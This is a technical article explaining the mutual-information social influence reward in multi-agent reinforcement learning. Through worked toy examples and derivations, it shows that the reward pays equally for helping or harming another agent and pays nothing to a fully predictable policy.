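# Why mutual-information influence rewards do not distinguish helping from harming

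## Mutual information as a reward for influencing another agent

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each timestep it observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, which gives the probability of each available action in each situation the agent can observe. The adjustments make actions that led to more reward more likely. A policy that puts all its probability on one action is deterministic.

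Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several such learners in one environment, where each agent's actions change what the others observe and the rewards they receive. The reward often has two parts. Environmental reward comes from the task itself, such as one point for every apple an agent collects. The designer adds intrinsic reward to encourage useful behaviour that the task does not directly reward, such as exploring unfamiliar places.

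In one family of intrinsic rewards, an agent receives a reward for changing what other agents do. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known version, which gives an agent an extra reward, the influence reward, whenever its action shifts another agent's action probabilities. The rewarded agent is called the influencer, and the other is called the influenced agent.

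### Why designers wanted a reward based on actions alone

The influence reward was meant to encourage cooperation in social dilemmas, where each agent gains by defecting although all of them would do better if all cooperated. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, studied one such dilemma in Cleanup, a video game for five agents. Apples in a field are worth one point each, but they grow only while a separate aquifer stays reasonably clean. Waste keeps building up in the aquifer, so somebody has to leave the field to clean it. Each agent earns more by staying in the field while others clean, but if all five stay, no apples grow. Agents that learned from environmental reward alone did badly in this game.

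As a remedy, Hughes and colleagues tried penalizing inequality. An agent lost reward when others earned more than it did, and lost much less when it earned more than they did (the best weights were 5 and 0.05). This improved cooperation, but every agent had to observe a smoothed record of every player's reward at every timestep. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) had taken a related approach, adding the partners' rewards to an agent's own. They found that even one such agent can make a group more likely to settle on a good outcome.

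An agent can observe another agent's actions but not its reward, which is a number inside the training software. In an earlier manuscript with the same title as the 2019 paper, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) called the sharing of rewards an unrealistic assumption. They also objected to hand-crafted social rewards, such as a penalty for eating more than a fair share of the food, because a designer has to write a new one for each environment. They wanted a reward that an agent could compute from other agents' actions alone.

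### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Their measure comes from information theory, which describes uncertainty purely in terms of probabilities. *CS5275 Lecture 8*, a set of university lecture notes (Scarlett, 2025), starts with single events. Learning that an event of probability $p$ has happened gives $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of information, which is zero for a certain event, one for the result of a fair coin toss, and three for a one-in-eight chance. Scarlett writes that the definition works "without any regard to significance or importance", so news of a house fire and news of a card draw carry the same number of bits if the two events were equally likely.

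Entropy is the average of this quantity over everything a random variable $X$ might turn out to be:

$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}$$

The entropy of $X$ measures how uncertain we are about $X$ before we observe it. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.469 bits, and a variable with only one possible value has zero. Entropy is in bits when calculated with base-2 logarithms and in nats when calculated with natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.693 nats.

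KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

If an engineer designs a code for data that follow $Q$, but the data really follow $P$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ is the average number of extra bits the code uses per symbol. It is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is not strictly a distance, though people often call it one, because swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes its value.

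Mutual information is about two variables, and measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\,|\,X)$$

Here $H(Y\,|\,X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains about $Y$ after seeing $X$. Mutual information is zero when the variables are independent, and it can never exceed the entropy of either one. If $Y$ is an exact copy of $X$, the mutual information equals the entropy of $X$. It is also symmetric, so $X$ provides as much information about $Y$ as $Y$ does about $X$.

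### The influence reward, step by step

Suppose that one agent, the influencer, moves first and that a second agent, the influenced agent, can see the move. Let $a$ be the influencer's action, $b$ the influenced agent's action, and $\pi(a)$ the probability that the influencer's policy gives to $a$ in the current situation. Jaques and colleagues proposed the following calculation.

1. The influencer takes its actual action $a$. The influenced agent, having seen it, has action probabilities $p(b\,|\,a)$.
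2. The calculation replaces $a$ with each alternative $a'$ that the influencer might have taken and works out the influenced agent's probabilities $p(b\,|\,a')$ in each case. Everything else stays as it was, including the influenced agent's view of the world and the memory its neural network carries over from earlier timesteps. Together these rows of probabilities form the response table.
3. Averaging the rows gives the baseline distribution, with the influencer's own policy as the weights: $\bar p(b) = \sum_{a'} \pi(a')\,p(b\,|\,a')$. The actual action is one of the rows in this average.
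4. The influence reward is the KL divergence of the actual row from the baseline: $c(a) = D\big(p(\cdot\,|\,a)\,\|\,\bar p\big)$.
5. The influencer trains on a weighted sum $r = \alpha e + \beta c$, where $e$ is its environmental reward and the designer picks the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

When there are several influenced agents, the influencer's reward is the sum of the divergences for each agent. Filling in a large response table completely is slow, but sampling some of the alternatives gives an estimate of the baseline.

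The baseline is an average that gives the best prediction of the influenced agent's action available to an observer who knows the response table and the influencer's policy but hasn't seen the influencer's action. Jaques and colleagues describe it as the influenced agent's policy if it did not consider the influencer. That description is convenient but not quite accurate, because an agent that had never been able to see the influencer might have learned to do something else entirely.

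Jaques and colleagues tried several measures and found the method robust to the choice, so KL divergence is not essential either. In their basic experiment, the best settings used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL divergence) in Cleanup and pointwise mutual information in Harvest, a game where agents that pick apples too fast stop them from growing back. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm $\log\,[\,p(b\,|\,a)/\bar p(b)\,]$ for a single pair of actions.

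### Why its average is the mutual information

The influence reward belongs to one action in one situation. To see what an influencer earns in the long run from a given policy, average $c(a)$ over the actions that the policy produces:

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,c(a) = \sum_a \pi(a) \sum_b p(b\,|\,a)\,\log \frac{p(b\,|\,a)}{\bar p(b)}$$

$$= \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log \frac{p(a,b)}{\pi(a)\,\bar p(b)}$$

$$= I(A;B)$$

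The first line writes out the KL divergence. The second multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by $\pi(a)$ and replaces $\pi(a)\,p(b\,|\,a)$ with $p(a,b)$, the joint probability of the two actions. The result is the mutual information between the influencer's action $A$ and the influenced agent's action $B$ in a fixed situation. So an agent that maximises its average influence reward is maximising the mutual information between its own actions and the other agent's.

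The derivation needs the same weights $\pi$ in the baseline and in the outer average, so the baseline must use the influencer's own policy. The identity holds for KL divergence and for pointwise mutual information. The best basic run in Cleanup used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which does not average to the mutual information, so that run was optimising a closely related quantity. Jaques and colleagues add that whether a trained policy comes to approximate the mutual information depends on the learning dynamics.

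According to the paper, rewarding the influencer with $c(a)$ for each action makes learning easier than rewarding it with the average, which is the mutual information. Mutual information describes a whole policy and is symmetric between the two agents, whereas $c(a)$ scores each action separately and measures influence in one direction, from the influencer to the influenced agent. The influencer can therefore learn which of its actions had the effect.

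The influence reward is related to empowerment, an older idea from single-agent work. Empowerment is the largest mutual information an agent could achieve between its actions and its own later observations by choosing its action probabilities. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, informally describe a highly empowered agent as one with the potential to have a large effect on the world. Jaques and colleagues present the influence reward as a social form of empowerment, in which another agent's action replaces the agent's own later observations. However, empowerment is a maximum over all the ways an agent could act, while the influence reward scores the influencer's current policy, and only training pushes that policy towards the maximum.

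### Where the response table comes from

The influencer, or the software that trains it, must be able to fill in the response table. The simplest way is to use centralised training, where one program has access to every agent's policy network. It can feed the influenced agent's network each alternative action in turn and read off the probabilities. In this version, Jaques and colleagues split the agents into influencers, which act first, and influenced agents, which respond within the same timestep, so that no two agents' actions depend on each other.

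Agents that train independently have no such access, so Jaques and colleagues gave each agent a second network that models the other agents. It learns from observed behaviour to predict everyone's next actions from their previous actions and the agent's own view of the scene. The agent feeds its own hypothetical actions into this model and computes the influence reward from the predictions. The influence now runs from one timestep to the next, so every agent can influence every other. Because a poor model gives a noisy reward, an agent collected influence reward only for agents within its field of view, where predictions were better. Jaques and colleagues noted that this might encourage agents to stay close to one another, but did not consider it a problem.

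Researchers still compare an agent's actual action with alternatives, but have changed which effects they compare. *MAGIC* (2026) uses a learned model to predict teammates' future states under the actual action and under a replacement, and turns the difference into an intrinsic reward. It then gates this reward using the team's advantage, a measure of whether the team is doing better than expected on the task. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still averages over the agent's current policy, but applies this averaging to the parts of the environment that respond directly to the agent's action. Both methods differ from the 2019 formula, and results for one may not hold for the other.

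### The gate game

A small invented example shows the arithmetic. The influencer opens or blocks a gate with equal probability. The influenced agent sees the gate, then advances or waits. It advances with probability 0.9 if the gate is open and 0.1 if the gate is blocked.

| Influencer's action | Advance | Wait | Influence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.531 bits |
| Block | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.531 bits |
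| Baseline (average of the two rows) | 0.5 | 0.5 | |

The baseline probability of advancing is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$. For an open gate the influence reward is therefore

$$c(\text{open}) = 0.9 \log_2 \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.763 - 0.232 = 0.531 \text{ bits}$$

For a blocked gate, the same two terms appear in the opposite order, and the sum is again 0.531 bits. Since both actions earn this amount, the average reward is also 0.531 bits. This equals the mutual information, because the influenced agent's action has an entropy of 1 bit before the gate is observed and 0.469 bits afterwards, a difference of 0.531. Scarlett treats the same structure as a communication problem, where a random bit is sent along a line that flips it with probability $\delta$. For a fair bit, the mutual information is 1 bit minus the entropy of the flip, and the gate game is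 the case $\delta = 0.1$.

The reward depends on how much the influenced agent's behavior changes with the gate. If the agent advanced half the time whether the gate was open or blocked, both rows of the response table would equal the baseline and both actions would earn zero. If it advanced with probability 0.6 at an open gate and 0.4 at a blocked one, each action would earn 0.029 bits. If it always advanced at an open gate and never at a blocked one, each action would earn one bit. The calculation does not include what the influenced agent gains by getting through or loses by being stuck.

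### Two claims about the reward

The equal reward for opening and blocking is an instance of the first claim about influence rewards, that they reinforce blocking, threatening and withholding as readily as helping. This property is called sign indifference, because the reward depends on the size of a behavioural change and not on whether the change benefits or harms the influenced agent. Shah and colleagues describe the 2019 reward as one for an agent's causal effect on others "regardless of whether this benefits itself or its targets". Jaques and colleagues conceded early on that an agent might influence another in a non-cooperative way, though in their experiments the influence reward was accompanied by more cooperation.

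The second claim is that influence rewards encourage an agent to stay unpredictable, because a deterministic policy has no counterfactual influence. In the gate game the influencer tosses a fair coin, and by this claim its reward depends on the coin as well as the gate.

Both claims are about a formula. Trained agents may not behave as it implies, because an influencer usually also receives environmental reward, and the agents it influences may be learning too.

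## From the formula: the other agent's payoff plays no part

The equal rewards for opening and blocking in the gate game could be an accident of a symmetrical example, so the general claim needs a proof. Here is the influence reward again:

$$c(a) = D\Big(p(\cdot\,|\,a)\,\Big\|\,\sum_{a'} \pi(a')\,p(\cdot\,|\,a')\Big)$$

Everything on the right-hand side comes from the response table $p$ or the influencer's policy $\pi$. The formula does not contain $u(a,b)$, the payoff to the influenced agent when the influencer does $a$ and the influenced agent responds with $b$. So if two games have the same response table and the same influencer's policy, every action earns the same influence reward in both, whatever the influenced agent gains or loses. With several influenced agents, the reward is a sum of such terms, none of which contains $u$.

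Any reward calculated from $p$ and $\pi$ alone will be the same in both games, whether or not it uses KL divergence.

### Can payoffs change while behaviour stays the same?

One objection is that the influenced agent also learns, and its response table comes from training on its own payoffs. If different payoffs always led to different behaviour, the influence reward would depend on payoffs indirectly, and the proof would only cover pairs of games that never occur.

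But payoffs can change a great deal while a sensible agent carries on as before. Add to $u$ a bonus or penalty $g(a)$ that depends only on what the influencer did:

$$u'(a,b) = u(a,b) + g(a)$$

By the time the influenced agent chooses, $a$ has already happened, so it receives $g(a)$ whichever response it picks. The difference between any two responses is the same as before:

$$u'(a,b) - u'(a,b') = u(a,b) - u(a,b')$$

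An agent that chooses by comparing the payoffs of its responses will therefore make the same choices as before, however large $g(a)$ is and whether it is positive or negative.

Suppose the influenced agent follows a softmax rule, a common model of slightly noisy choice in which each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its payoff. Advancing earns 2.2 points if the gate is open and loses 2.2 if it is blocked, while waiting earns 0. Since $e^{2.2}$ is about 9, the agent advances with probability 0.9 at an open gate and 0.1 at a blocked one, as in the gate game's response table. Its average payoff is 1.98 points when the gate is open and −0.22 when it is blocked.

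If blocking the gate also drops 5 points' worth of apples at the influenced agent's feet, the agent's average payoff at a blocked gate rises to 4.78, and blocking becomes the kinder action. If blocking instead destroys 5 points' worth of the agent's stored food, the average falls to −5.22. The agent advances equally often in these two games and the original, and the influencer earns 0.531 bits for blocking in all three.

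Game theorists call payoffs like $g(a)$ nonstrategic. *Decomposition of games* (2019) describes how to split any finite game into three components. One of them, the nonstrategic component, consists of payoffs that depend only on what the other players do. According to *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010), two games that differ only in this component have identical equilibria. The component mainly affects efficiency, meaning whether another outcome would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. The influencer's own environmental reward doesn't include $g(a)$, so adding $g(a)$ to the other agent's payoff gives neither agent a reason to change its policy.

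An agent's choices show how it ranks its own options after the influencer has acted, but not how it ranks the influencer's actions, because it never gets to choose among those. If a man hands over his wallet at gunpoint, we can infer that he prefers losing the wallet to being shot, but not whether he would have preferred to avoid the robber altogether.

The argument is exact for a single exchange but needs qualifying over a long game. An agent that loses 5 points at every blocked gate may learn to avoid gates, or the influencer, so its payoffs then affect its behaviour. The influence reward would still measure only how much that behaviour changed, and an agent that flees the influencer can shift its action probabilities by the same amount as one that follows it.

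### Renaming the actions

The same conclusion follows from a symmetry of mutual information. The formula is a sum over pairs of actions, and the names of the actions don't enter it. If $\sigma$ shuffles the influencer's actions and $\tau$ shuffles the influenced agent's, then

$$I(\sigma(A);\tau(B)) = I(A;B)$$

because the shuffled sum contains the same terms in a different order.

Swapping "advance" and "wait" in the influenced agent's policy in the gate game makes it wait at open gates and advance into blocked ones, nine times out of ten in each case. With the payoffs unchanged, its average falls from 1.98 to 0.22 points at an open gate and from −0.22 to −1.98 at a blocked one. The influencer still earns 0.531 bits for either of its own actions.

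Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, encountered this symmetry while training interfaces that turn a person's signals into a machine's actions. They wanted to score an interface without knowing what the person was trying to do, and one candidate score was the information that passes from the person's commands to the next state of the world. But if someone randomly shuffles the keys of a keyboard, each key still types exactly one character, so the score stays the same even though the keyboard is much harder to use. They therefore added a second term, the information that passes from the state of the world to the user's commands, assuming that people give noisier commands through an unintuitive interface. The second term relies on this assumption about the user, and the original score is still symmetric.

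Because of this symmetry, mutual information can be the same whether a person usually succeeds or always fails. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, consider a person who holds one of two equally likely goals. The person uses an interface that delivers the intended goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in a failure that looks the same for both goals. An observer who sees the outcome therefore learns the goal (1 bit) nine times in ten and nothing otherwise, so the mutual information between goal and outcome is 0.9 bits. If the interface is rewired to deliver the other goal whenever it would have delivered the intended one, the mutual information is still 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that no statistic with this symmetry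 can guarantee any minimum level of success.

Their theorem is about goals and outcomes, and the influence reward has no variable for any agent's goal. They list this reward among related objectives and don't claim that the theorem covers it. But the theorem relies on the fact that relabelling a variable's values doesn't change mutual information, and that fact also applies to the influence reward.

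### Other measures of the same change

Jaques and colleagues also tried the Jensen–Shannon divergence and pointwise mutual information, so it's worth checking whether either brings in the influenced agent's welfare.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their midpoint and averages the two results. For an open gate, the actual row is (0.9, 0.1), the baseline is (0.5, 0.5), and the midpoint is (0.7, 0.3). The divergences from the midpoint are 0.168 and 0.126 bits, which average to 0.147. A blocked gate gives the same numbers with the columns swapped, so the result is again 0.147 bits.

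Pointwise mutual information can be negative. When the gate is open, the influencer receives $\log_2(0.9/0.5) = 0.848$ bits if the other agent advances and $\log_2(0.1/0.5) = -2.322$ bits if it waits. A negative value means only that the response was less likely than under the baseline, whether or not it was good for anyone. When the gate is blocked, the influencer receives 0.848 bits if the other agent waits and $-2.322$ bits if it advances. Averaged over the responses, the reward is again 0.531 bits for either of the influencer's actions.

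### Four cases with one response table

The table below uses the 0.9/0.1 responses for four encounters. In each, the influencer is equally likely to take the action in the first column or the alternative in brackets. The payoffs are invented. The shortcut saves 5 points, the food at the end of the path is worth 5, and the store holds food worth 10. The influenced agent loses 5 points if it hands over food and 20 if it refuses an armed demand. The gain or loss is the influenced agent's average payoff after the action minus its average after the alternative.

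| Influencer's action (alternative) | Probability of the response (after the alternative) | Influenced agent's gain or loss | Influence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives directions to a shortcut (says nothing) | Takes the shortcut: 0.9 (0.1) | +4 | 0.531 bits |
| Blocks a path to food (leaves it clear) | Takes the path: 0.1 (0.9) | −4.5 | 0.531 bits |
| Aims a weapon and demands food (keeps it lowered) | Hands over food: 0.9 (0.1) | −6 | 0.531 bits |
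| Withholds the key to a food store (hands it over) | Goes to the store: 0.1 (0.9) | −9 | 0.531 bits |

Multiplying the losses by a thousand, or turning them into gains with the payoff swap above, would not change the last column as long as the responses stayed the same. The reward for the alternatives in brackets is also 0.531 bits.

The influencer earns a reward for withholding the key, even though it does nothing, because the baseline averages over everything it might have done, including handing the key over. If a designer instead measured influence against the response to inaction, withholding the key would earn zero. Giving directions, blocking the path and aiming the weapon would each earn 2.54 bits, so the other harms would still be rewarded as much as the help.

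An influencer also gets zero influence reward for harm that leaves the influenced agent's action probabilities unchanged, such as stealing food that the agent never knew about. It also gets zero for giving the agent a gift that the agent never notices.

### Published statements of the indifference

Several researchers have written, some more bluntly than others, that the influence reward does not depend on whether the influence helps or harms the other agent. Jaques and colleagues are cautious about non-cooperative influence, writing that whether the reward always produces cooperation may depend on the environment, the task, and the balance between environmental reward and influence reward. They add that influence is arguably necessary for coordination, since two agents moving an object together must respond to each other. That's fair, but two agents struggling over an object also respond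 to each other.

Shah and colleagues say more bluntly that the reward ignores who benefits. They don't derive this, but it is easy to see from the formula. In their own method, a designer can choose whose empowerment an agent maximises. An egoistic agent tries to increase its own empowerment, and an altruistic agent tries to increase another's. As they point out, the influence reward doesn't offer this choice.

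Researchers working on exploration noticed the problem independently in the same year that Jaques and colleagues published their reward. *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) builds an exploration bonus from the mutual information between one agent's behaviour and another's next state. It then points out that this measure "does not provide the value of these interactions" and adds a second bonus that does.

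### What it takes to add a sign

Jiang, Ding and Lu (2024) give the clearest demonstration in *Settling Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordinated Exploration by Novelty Sharing*. They construct two states in which one agent's action affects whether another agent receives 1, 5 or 9. In their method, these amounts represent novelty, or how unfamiliar the things the other agent goes on to see are. In both states, action 1 leads to 5 with probability 0.8 and to each of the other amounts with probability 0.1. Action 2 leads, with probability 0.8, to 1 in the first state and to 9 in the second. The second state is the first with the labels 1 and 9 exchanged, so the mutual information is the same in both, whatever the agent's policy.

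To fix this, Jiang and colleagues multiply each logarithm in the mutual information by the other agent's payoff. The table below shows both versions, calculated from their probabilities, for an agent that takes the two actions equally often.

| State and action | Other agent's average amount | Unweighted reward (bits) | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, action 1 | 5.0 | 0.447 | 3.10 |
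| State 1, action 2 | 2.2 | 0.447 | −0.42 |
| State 2, action 1 | 5.0 | 0.447 | 1.37 |
| State 2, action 2 | 7.8 | 0.447 | 4.89 |

With the weights, the more generous action earns more in each state. All four actions earn the same without them, including the one that cuts the other agent's average payoff from 5.0 to 2.2. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments on cooperative tasks, weighted mutual information worked significantly better than ordinary mutual information.

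A more direct approach measures the change in the other agent's expected return, the total reward it can expect from now on, instead of information. Wang and colleagues' second bonus, the value of interaction, compares the other agent's expected return with its average over the influencer's situation and action. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) adapts this to score single actions. In the blocked-path example from the four-case table, the influenced agent expects 4.5 points if the path is clear and nothing if the influencer blocks it, so the average is 2.25. Leaving the path clear therefore scores +2.25 and blocking it scores −2.25, whereas the influence reward gave both actions 0.531 bits. Jaques and colleagues suggested something similar as future work, a form of "empathy" in which an agent simulates how its actions affect another agent's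 value function (that agent's estimate of its future reward).

All of these repairs use information that the influence reward was designed not to need. Jiang and colleagues' agents send each other their novelty scores during training, and Wang and colleagues give every agent access to the others' rewards and value functions. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) notes that rewards for benevolence or equality also require access to the other agents' rewards. As the payoff swap shows, a reward that uses actions alone can't distinguish benefit from injury unless a designer specifies by hand which responses count as good.

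The altruistic agents of Shah and colleagues partly avoid this problem. To estimate another agent's empowerment, an agent needs a model of how the other's actions affect the world, but not of its rewards. Blocking a path usually leaves the other agent with fewer outcomes to choose between, which lowers its empowerment, so an altruistic agent would avoid doing it. But a person can have many options without having the ones they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an assistant that can either help a person with their four possible goals or give them control of seven switches that are irrelevant to all four. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would give them the switches, because over three timesteps the switches provide 9 bits of empowerment and the useful help provides 3.70.

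### Stronger pressure earns more

In a particular game, helping and harming may change behaviour by very different amounts, and then they earn different rewards.

Suppose that the influencer again chooses between two actions at even odds, and that the influenced agent gives the favoured response with probability $q$ after one and $1-q$ after the other. As in the gate game, the influence reward is 1 bit minus the entropy of a coin with bias $q$:

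| Responses | Influence reward |
|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.029 bits |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.119 bits |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.531 bits |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.919 bits |

For small shifts away from an even split, the reward grows roughly with the square of the shift, so moving from 0.6 to 0.7 doubles the shift and roughly quadruples the reward. If advice sways the other agent only sometimes (0.7/0.3) and a threat nearly always works (0.99/0.01), threatening earns almost eight times as much as advising. A trusted adviser would likewise earn more than a bully whose threats are ignored.

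The influenced agent's payoffs do affect the reward indirectly, through its responses. In the softmax example, the payoffs for advancing and waiting differed by 2.2 points. Raising the difference to 4.6 points sharpens the response probabilities from 0.9/0.1 to 0.99/0.01 and increases the influence reward from 0.531 to 0.919 bits. So an influencer earns more when the other agent's choice makes a bigger difference to its payoff. The influencer can widen that difference by making one response much better or the other much worse. The softmax agent reacts identically to both, so the formula doesn't favour either, but one may be easier than the other in a given environment. In many games it takes less effort to spoil an option than to improve one, and there the reward would tend to encourage harm.

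### Environmental reward can break the tie

The influencer trains on $\alpha e + \beta c$, so when two actions earn the same influence reward $c$, its own environmental reward $e$ can lead it to favour one of them. It won't necessarily take that action every time. As it takes the other action less often, that action becomes more surprising and earns more influence reward, which pulls the policy back towards a mixture.

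Environmental reward does not always favour helping either. If all the agents share a reward, an influencer that blocks a teammate reduces its own reward. But in a social dilemma where each agent collects its own apples, an influencer that keeps a rival out of the orchard may get more apples for itself.

For example, every agent in Cleanup and Harvest, the games Jaques and colleagues used, has a fining beam. Firing it takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 points from any agent it hits. The 50 points come off the victim's environmental reward and don't affect the shooter's environmental or influence reward, so the shooter directly loses only 1 point.

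Whether that penalty deters firing depends on $\beta$. In the runs where each agent modelled the others, the best values of $\beta$ were 0.620 for Cleanup and 2.521 for Harvest, both with KL divergence. Suppose, for illustration, that firing changed another agent's behaviour as much as the gate does, that $\alpha$ was 1, and that the software used natural logarithms, so that 0.531 bits becomes 0.368 nats. An influencer that fired on half its timesteps would lose an average of 0.5 points a step. With the Cleanup weight, it would gain 0.23 points a step for each agent that responded, which is a net loss if only one did. With the Harvest weight, it would gain 0.93 points a step for each, which is a net gain even with one. Real agents may respond to the beam much less sharply.

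### Interference pays more than disabling over a whole episode

A reinforcement learner maximises a sum of future rewards, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. Jaques and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per timestep. This matters particularly when the influencer harms the other agent by permanently disabling it. A disabled agent can't respond to anything, so every row of its response table is the same and the influence reward is zero for the rest of the episode.

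Compare this with an influencer that opens and blocks a gate at random on every timestep, for an influenced agent that keeps coming back. It earns 0.531 bits each time, and over an unlimited episode the discounted total is

$$\frac{0.531}{1 - 0.99} \approx 53 \text{ bits}$$

Even an episode of 100 steps is worth about 34 bits, far more than a single permanent block earns. The baseline includes the actual action with weight $\pi(a)$, so $\bar p(b)$ is at least $\pi(a)\,p(b\,|\,a)$, and the influence reward can't exceed $\log_2(1/\pi(a))$. If blocking was one of two equally likely options, it can earn at most 1 bit. The influencer at the gate exceeds that total on its second timestep.

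So the reward does discourage one kind of harm, since an influencer that values future influence has a reason to keep other agents active and able to respond. This may be part of why the influencer let its partner out in the trapped-agent experiment, described in a later section. But the same sum gives it no reason to stop interfering. Alternately opening and blocking a gate for the whole episode yields 53 bits, and so does alternating between useful directions and silence if the responses are as strong.

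Permanent help also ends the reward. If the influencer gives the other agent its own key to the food store, the agent can come and go as it likes. Nothing the influencer does about the door affects the agent any more, so the influence reward from the door stops, just as it would if the influencer had bricked up the door. If handing over the key was one of two equally likely options, the influencer received at most 1 bit for it. An influencer that keeps the key and decides afresh at every timestep whether to unlock the door can go on receiving reward for as long as the other agent is hungry.

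## From the formula: a fully predictable agent earns nothing

The influencer with the key goes on earning only while its decision is uncertain. Suppose instead that it unlocks the door every time. Its policy is then deterministic, with $\pi(a^*) = 1$ for unlocking and zero for every alternative, and only one term survives in the baseline:

$$\bar p(b) = \sum_{a'} \pi(a')\,p(b\,|\,a') = p(b\,|\,a^*)$$

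The baseline is now the same distribution as the actual response, so the KL divergence between them is zero and the influencer earns nothing. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is also zero for equal distributions, and so is pointwise mutual information, which becomes the logarithm of 1.

The hungry agent may depend completely on that door. The response table shows this dependence in its row for leaving the door locked, but that row has zero weight in the baseline.

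Harmful agents also earn no influence reward if their actions never vary. A robber who aims a weapon at every encounter, and whose victim hands over food every time, earns nothing. The same is true of an influencer that controls who eats from an apple tree by standing guard all day with its fining beam ready, and never has to fire because the others have learned to keep away.

### The entropy bound

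A policy doesn't have to be exactly deterministic to earn very little. Mutual information never exceeds the entropy of either variable, so the average influence reward is at most the entropy of the influencer's policy:

$$I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A\,|\,B) \le H(A)$$

An influencer that takes the same action 99% of the time has an entropy of 0.081 bits, so its average reward is at most 0.081 bits, even if the other agent responds to every action it takes.

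The 53 bits calculated earlier for an influencer that repeatedly opens and blocks a gate therefore depend on it choosing randomly. If it alternated strictly and its network stored its last move, its policy would be deterministic at each timestep. It would then earn nothing, even though it would interrupt the other agent just as often.

### The rarer action earns more

When the influencer in the gate game was equally likely to open or block the gate, both actions received the same reward. The table keeps the responses the same and changes only how often the influencer opens the gate.

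| Probability of opening | Reward for opening (bits) | Reward for blocking (bits) | Average (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 0.7 | 0.226 | 0.992 | 0.456 |
| 0.9 | 0.036 | 1.786 | 0.211 |
| 0.99 | 0.0005 | 2.437 | 0.025 |

Take the row for 0.9. The baseline probability of advancing is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, which is close to the 0.9 that follows an open gate and far from the 0.1 that follows a blocked one. The two rewards are

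$$c(\text{open}) = 0.9 \log_2 \frac{0.9}{0.82} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{0.1}{0.18} = 0.036 \text{ bits}$$

$$c(\text{block}) = 0.1 \log_2 \frac{0.1}{0.82} + 0.9 \log_2 \frac{0.9}{0.18} = 1.786 \text{ bits}$$

Blocking earns about fifty times as much as opening only because it is rarer. The common action contributes most of the baseline, so the response to it barely differs from the baseline, while the response to the rare action differs much more. If the influencer blocked nine times in ten, the two rewards would swap and an occasional opening would earn 1.786 bits, so the rarer action earns more whether it helps or harms.

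The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Jaques and colleagues used in their best basic Cleanup run, has the same bias in a milder form. At 0.9 it gives 0.010 bits for opening and 0.421 for blocking. It cannot exceed 1 bit, which caps the reward for very rare actions.

However, rarity raises an action's reward only if the other agent responds differently to that action. Suppose the influencer can also whistle while opening the gate, and the other agent ignores the whistling. Opening with a whistle then has the same row in the response table as plain opening, and both are compared with the same baseline, so they earn the same reward no matter how rarely the influencer whistles.

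### Which way training pushes the policy

The rewards in the table are for policies that stay fixed. A learning influencer will shift probability towards whatever earns more, and the baseline will shift with it. To find where this leads, write the average reward as a function of the policy:

$$I(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a) \sum_b p(b\,|\,a) \ln p(b\,|\,a) \;-\; \sum_b \bar p(b) \ln \bar p(b)$$

Since $\bar p(b)$ contains $\pi(a)$ with the coefficient $p(b\,|\,a)$, differentiating with respect to the probability of one action gives

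$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial \pi(a)} = \sum_b p(b\,|\,a) \ln p(b\,|\,a) - \sum_b p(b\,|\,a)\big[\ln \bar p(b) + 1\big] = c(a) - 1$$

in nats. The 1 is the same for every action. Probabilities must add up to 1, so any increase for one action comes out of another, and the constants cancel. Moving a little probability from $a'$ to $a$ changes the average reward at the rate $c(a) - c(a')$.

The influencer's learning algorithm doesn't need to account for the effect of the influencer's own policy on the baseline. Standard policy-gradient algorithms treat the reward as a number that doesn't depend on the policy, and make each action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. With $c(a)$ as the reward, the average update in a single-step game points in exactly the direction that increases the mutual information fastest, because the algorithm ignores only the constant, which doesn't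 change this direction.

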